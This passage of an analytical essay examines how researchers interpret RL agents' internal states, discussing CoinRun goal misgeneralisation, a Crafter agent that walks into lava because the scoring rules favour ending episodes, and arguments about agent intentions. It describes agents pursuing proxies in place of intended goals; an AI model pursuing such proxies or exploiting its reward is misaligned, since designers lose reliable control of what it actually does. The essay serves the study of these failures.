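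On familiar levels, the agent almost always succeeds, so counting down the steps works as well as predicting success. Training did push the output towards the discounted reward, so on a theory that ties content to training, the output could still represent value and be wrong on new levels. But someone who saw the label and the accurate numbers would expect the estimate to fall when a new buzzsaw blocked the way, and neither the label nor the accuracy supports that expectation. Testing it requires comparing the estimates with the rewards that follow in situations where a simpler quantity, such as the number of steps left in a memorised level, would give a different answer.

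It is also a mistake to infer from "the agent has a reward function" that some state of its network represents reward. The CoinRun network's only input is a 64-by-64-pixel image. The reward goes to the training program, which uses it to change the network's weights.

Hilton and colleagues labelled the network's features by hand after looking at the images that activated each one most strongly. They called one feature "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and all its example images contained buzzsaws. Jacob Hilton later pointed out, in a comment on a forum post by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, that the network often uses this feature for platforms with no buzzsaws. The strongest examples can all share something that contributes only a little to the feature, so a label based on them also needs checking on ordinary images.

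### The coin and the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a PPO agent on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

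Before this test, "the agent is going for the coin" was the natural description. The designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, and it reliably did so. But each successful run also took the agent to the right, to the end of the level and up to a wall. These always coincided with reaching the coin, so the reward was the same whichever of them the network responded to. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

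The result also cast doubt on an earlier interpretation. Hilton and colleagues had found a feature that seemed to detect coins, and their tools showed that coins raised the value estimate. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer raised the estimate, and no feature detected it independently of its surroundings. They also ran the network that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it too ignored moved coins. Hilton replied that the new levels came from a slightly different version of the game, where the coin feature might be less active, or just as active but with less effect on the value estimate.

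Whether a network has made an error depends on what its features represent. In *Understanding RL Vision*, a network's value estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to appear next to a wall. Hilton and colleagues describe this as the network hallucinating a coin. The network did misrepresent the scene if the feature means "coin", but not if it means "yellowish curve beside a wall".

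Counting coins alone would not have exposed the mistake. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way to the end. The small difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by working out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent got the coin slightly more often than that, so the coin may have had some effect on its behavior.

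Later studies have mostly examined what makes an agent respond to one feature instead of another. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

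*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy may have no effect if they are too rare. Suppose a mouse is meant to fetch cheese, the cheese is in the corner of the maze in 99% of training levels, and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 on each of the other levels, or at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the policy is within 0.02 of the best possible average return, it can end with this policy. The paper proposes choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best return available. A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is not in the corner, so the training program keeps choosing those levels. In the paper's experiments, this made agents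 more robust, though some still went to the corner.

The order of training also matters. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They trained 12 agents on one object and 96 on two objects in succession. They then had each agent choose between two objects, using 276 different pairs. An agent trained to reach a red cross, for example, might have to choose between a blue cross and a red ring.

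The choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted scores for the objects to its choices between some of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the other pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents often kept responses from the first stage through the second, and reversing the stages could change the final preferences considerably if the two objects shared a feature. Colour mattered more in an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line.

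An agent's response to its training object can therefore combine responses to several features, in proportions that depend on its history. Even if the agent always reached the red cross in training, "its goal is the red cross" would be too simple. The scores are the researchers' summary of the agent's choices, and they don't show that the network represents some objects as better than others.

Sometimes one can see the problem by reading the policy, without moving anything in the environment. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree solved that layout but contained no general way of reaching the goal. As expected, the agent got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava. After training on random layouts, the agent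 could solve them.

Moving the coin shows what the trained network responds to, but not what its states mean. On Dretske's account, a state represents whatever learning recruited it to indicate, and in the original levels the coin, the wall and the end of the level all fit that description equally well. The network might also simply make "right" highly probable unless there is an obstacle to jump over, without representing the end of the level.

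### The critic and the agent

Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's critic, comparing its value estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. These results make it natural to report that the agent believes the end wall is the best place to be.

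They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. An agent that acted on the critic's estimate would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. The actor had learned something closer to "move right" and the critic something closer to "being at the wall is good", and neither had learned about the coin.

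The mistake is easy to make because the critic's output is a single number with a known target, while a list of action probabilities is harder to interpret, and because we use the word "agent" for the actor and critic together. In this case the actor and critic were two outputs of the same network and shared most of its layers, but they still did not match.

Finding that a critic encodes how a game works is weak evidence that the actor does too, because actors and critics often need different information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if the critic's errors dominate the training of shared layers, the features may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy. When the two are separate networks, Garcin and colleagues find that the actor's features mainly encode information relevant to action, while the critic's mainly encode value and the environment's dynamics.

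A critic affects behaviour through training, and Garcin and colleagues found that a separate critic plays an important part in exploration and in determining what data the agent collects. But the critic does this by influencing what the actor learns, which doesn't make its estimate a belief that the agent acts on.

### Deaths in lava

In the Crafter study, 69.0% of the 10,000 test episodes ended with the agent walking into lava. The critic's estimate was negative immediately before the agent did so in 71.84% of cases. Naderi and colleagues call states with negative predicted value "depressed states" and describe the deaths as suicide. They compare the agent to successful people who become depressed once they have nothing left to achieve.

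The scoring rules may provide a simpler explanation. Late in an episode, the agent has few rewards left to collect apart from the 0.1 it gains or loses with each point of health. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, losing a point and regaining it ten steps later has a net value of about −0.01, whereas walking into lava ends the episode without a penalty.

Suppose the agent has its full nine points of health but will now lose a point every ten steps until it dies, with no more rewards to collect. Its two options have roughly the following returns.

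| Option | Original rules | Extra penalty of 2 for death |
|---|---|---|
| enter lava now | 0 | −2 |
| carry on until health runs out | −0.57 | −1.39 |

Lava is the better option under the original rules, but the penalty makes carrying on better, partly because carrying on delays the penalty and the discount then shrinks it. Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for any death, including death in lava. This agent did not walk into lava to end episodes, and it was much better at collecting diamonds and eating plants, the two hardest achievements.

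The details of the deaths fit this account. Food, water or energy was at two or below in 99.2% of the states just before the agent entered lava, but health was still full in 57.2%, so the agent was often about to lose health but had not yet lost any. The figure of 71.84% would be easier to judge if we knew how often the estimate was negative in similar states where the agent did not enter lava. Some of the deaths may also have been accidents.

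The actor chooses the actions, so the critic's negative estimate did not make the agent choose lava, but it could have contributed during training. If the estimate for a state is −0.57 and the agent happens to step into lava, the prediction error is 0 + 0.99 × 0 − (−0.57) = 0.57. This positive error makes the same step more likely in future.

Naderi and colleagues give much of this explanation themselves, including the arithmetic of losing and regaining health. Using "depressed" only as shorthand for a negative estimate would do little harm, but they also suggest that agents need "a deeper meaning in their existence", which does not follow from a negative estimate. Changing the scoring rules was enough to stop the behaviour.

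A claim of depression should also predict a lasting state, not predicted by the scoring rules, that dulls the agent's response to rewards that are still available. This agent has no memory, so nothing can last from one step to the next unless it shows in the agent's observation. In the episode that Naderi and colleagues plot, the estimate stays near zero for hundreds of steps and then rises when the agent finds a diamond, as an accurate forecast would.

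### Intentions without planning

Some mental-state words may be easier to justify. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that model-free agents can have intentions of a limited kind. They compare these agents to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, which is fast and intuitive, rather than System 2, which is slow and deliberate, because a trained model-free agent looks up an action for each situation without deliberating. Philosophers have argued that people's habitual actions can be intentional. If so, intention doesn't require planning at the time of action.

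Ashton and Franklin then apply a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, under which a person intends an outcome X if she wants X, believes that her action might bring X about, and acts because of that belief. They suggest that an agent directly rewarded for X could be said to want it. If training made an action more probable because it led to X, they say, one could argue that the agent also meets the conditions about belief, though they admit that this may be "stretching belief too far".

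They want to identify algorithms' intentions because some laws, such as those against fraud, prohibit actions only when the intention is wrong. Nobody could apply those laws to an algorithm without some way to identify what it intends. They also think that intending an end includes intending the necessary means, so a system that recommends videos might intend to change its users' preferences if that were necessary to keep them watching.

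The CoinRun agent runs past the coin when the coin is somewhere new. Ashton and Franklin's account implies that the agent should want the coin, because the coin is its only source of reward. The reward function shows what the designers wanted and explains why training changed the weights as it did, but we can't infer from it what the trained agent pursues.

They mention another test of Duff's, on which an agent intends the effects without which it would consider its action a failure. For agents with value estimates, they suggest looking for something like disappointment. In CoinRun, this test suggests that the agent intends to reach the wall rather than the coin, because the critic's estimate falls after the agent passes through the wall, whereas the presence of a coin makes no discernible difference. Yet the actor keeps going right, so the agent does not act on the drop in the critic's estimate.

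Habits are also a weaker precedent than they appear. Ashton and Franklin rely on Markus Schlosser's argument that a habitual action can be intentional. But Schlosser requires a conscious intention, either at the time or earlier, and nothing in the case for model-free agents shows that they have ever had one.

It is still true that training made certain actions more probable because of their effects, and that the agent performs them now for that reason. This claim about the agent's history is close to Butlin's account of how reinforcement learning gives a system goals. Ashton and Franklin similarly conclude that such agents may count as intentional only in conjunction with the environment that trained them. That may be enough for some legal purposes, but it does not show that the agent believes anything about what its action will do.

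### When denial goes too far

Ashton and Franklin also infer from how model-free agents learn that they cannot predict the changes their actions will cause. The Sokoban agents show that this inference is unreliable, since a network trained only on reward learned to extend routes according to where each push would move a box. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a probe of a network without any recurrence predicted moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. "Model-free" describes how an agent was trained, so the term is not reliable evidence that the agent lacks a model, just as calling a variable "value" is not reliable evidence that it represents value.

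People also deny that an agent's states have content because the agent is simple, or because it consists only of weights and activations. Complicated networks also consist only of weights and activations, so that fact can't distinguish agents whose states have content from those whose states don't. A better test is whether a particular state carries information, whether the agent uses that information, and whether there is a standard by which the state could be wrong.

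These questions have good answers for the buzzsaw feature in CoinRun. Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights to make it blind to this feature, then tested it on 10,000 levels.

| Cause of failure | Original network | Edited network |
|---|---|---|
| buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% |
| enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| several causes, or another | 0.08% | 0.05% |

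The edit made the agent much worse at avoiding buzzsaws and had no measurable effect on anything else. A general disturbance would not have done this. The edited network must still have had other ways to detect buzzsaws, however, since the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of them when the researchers made them invisible.

There is also a plausible case of error, in which the value estimate fell from 94% to 85% for a single step because the network mistook the agent's own grey-blue figure, crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. Training had connected the buzzsaw feature to danger because buzzsaws end the game, but the crouching figure was harmless. If the feature instead means "round greyish thing", the network made no mistake, but it is then hard to explain why training connected the feature to a lower value.

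This network has no memory and no component trained to predict the next image, but there is good evidence that it detects buzzsaws and uses this to avoid them. The claim that it detects coins and goes to them began with the same methods, but later tests supported only the buzzsaw claim.

### Knowing that a diamond needs a pickaxe

"The agent knows that it needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond" could mean several things about the Crafter agent, and the evidence supports some of them much better than others.

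| Reading, from weakest to strongest | Evidence it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The critic gives its highest value when the agent has both | compare the four combinations | yes, in 95.61% of the states tested |
| The critic treats the diamond as worth more with the pickaxe | measure what the diamond adds in each case | only indirect |
| The actor's choices depend on the combination | edit the actor's input and compare action probabilities | not tested by these edits |
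| The network represents what the pickaxe makes possible | find and alter a state that carries the rule, or test new combinations | none |
| The agent knows the rule as a player does | show that it can use the rule for a new purpose | none |

The weakest reading is well supported, but only for states where the agent is about to collect the diamond. The researchers removed diamonds by replacing them with stone, which the agent can also mine, so they did not compare diamonds with empty space.

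For the next reading, the quantity to measure is

[V(diamond, pickaxe) − V(no diamond, pickaxe)] − [V(diamond, no pickaxe) − V(no diamond, no pickaxe)]

One could measure how much more a diamond adds to the critic's estimate when the agent has the pickaxe than when it doesn't. The difference is zero for a critic that just adds a fixed amount for each item, so a clearly positive difference would show that the critic combines the two. This measurement would be easy to add because Naderi and colleagues already measured such combined effects for water and food.

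Neither result would be evidence about the actor. To test the actor, researchers could remove the pickaxe from its input and see whether the action that collects things becomes less probable when the agent faces a diamond. Replacing the diamond with stone would not be a good control, because the same action collects stone. Even a clear drop in probability might reflect only a learned connection between this view, this inventory and this action.

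A network can respond correctly to a familiar combination without encoding what the pickaxe does, so a correct response doesn't show that it represents the rule. As with iron, a harder test would use states where the agent lacks the pickaxe but has the materials to make one. If the actor represents the rule, it should then head for a table and furnace. Researchers could also look for internal activity that represents the missing pickaxe, as they did for planned pushes in Sokoban.

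A human player who knows that collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe could stop a rival from getting a diamond by taking away the rival's pickaxe, even if she had never played that way before. To credit the Crafter agent with the same knowledge, we would need to see it use the rule for a purpose its training had never rewarded. The agent has a single fixed reward and no input that could give it a new purpose, so nobody could run this test without changing it.
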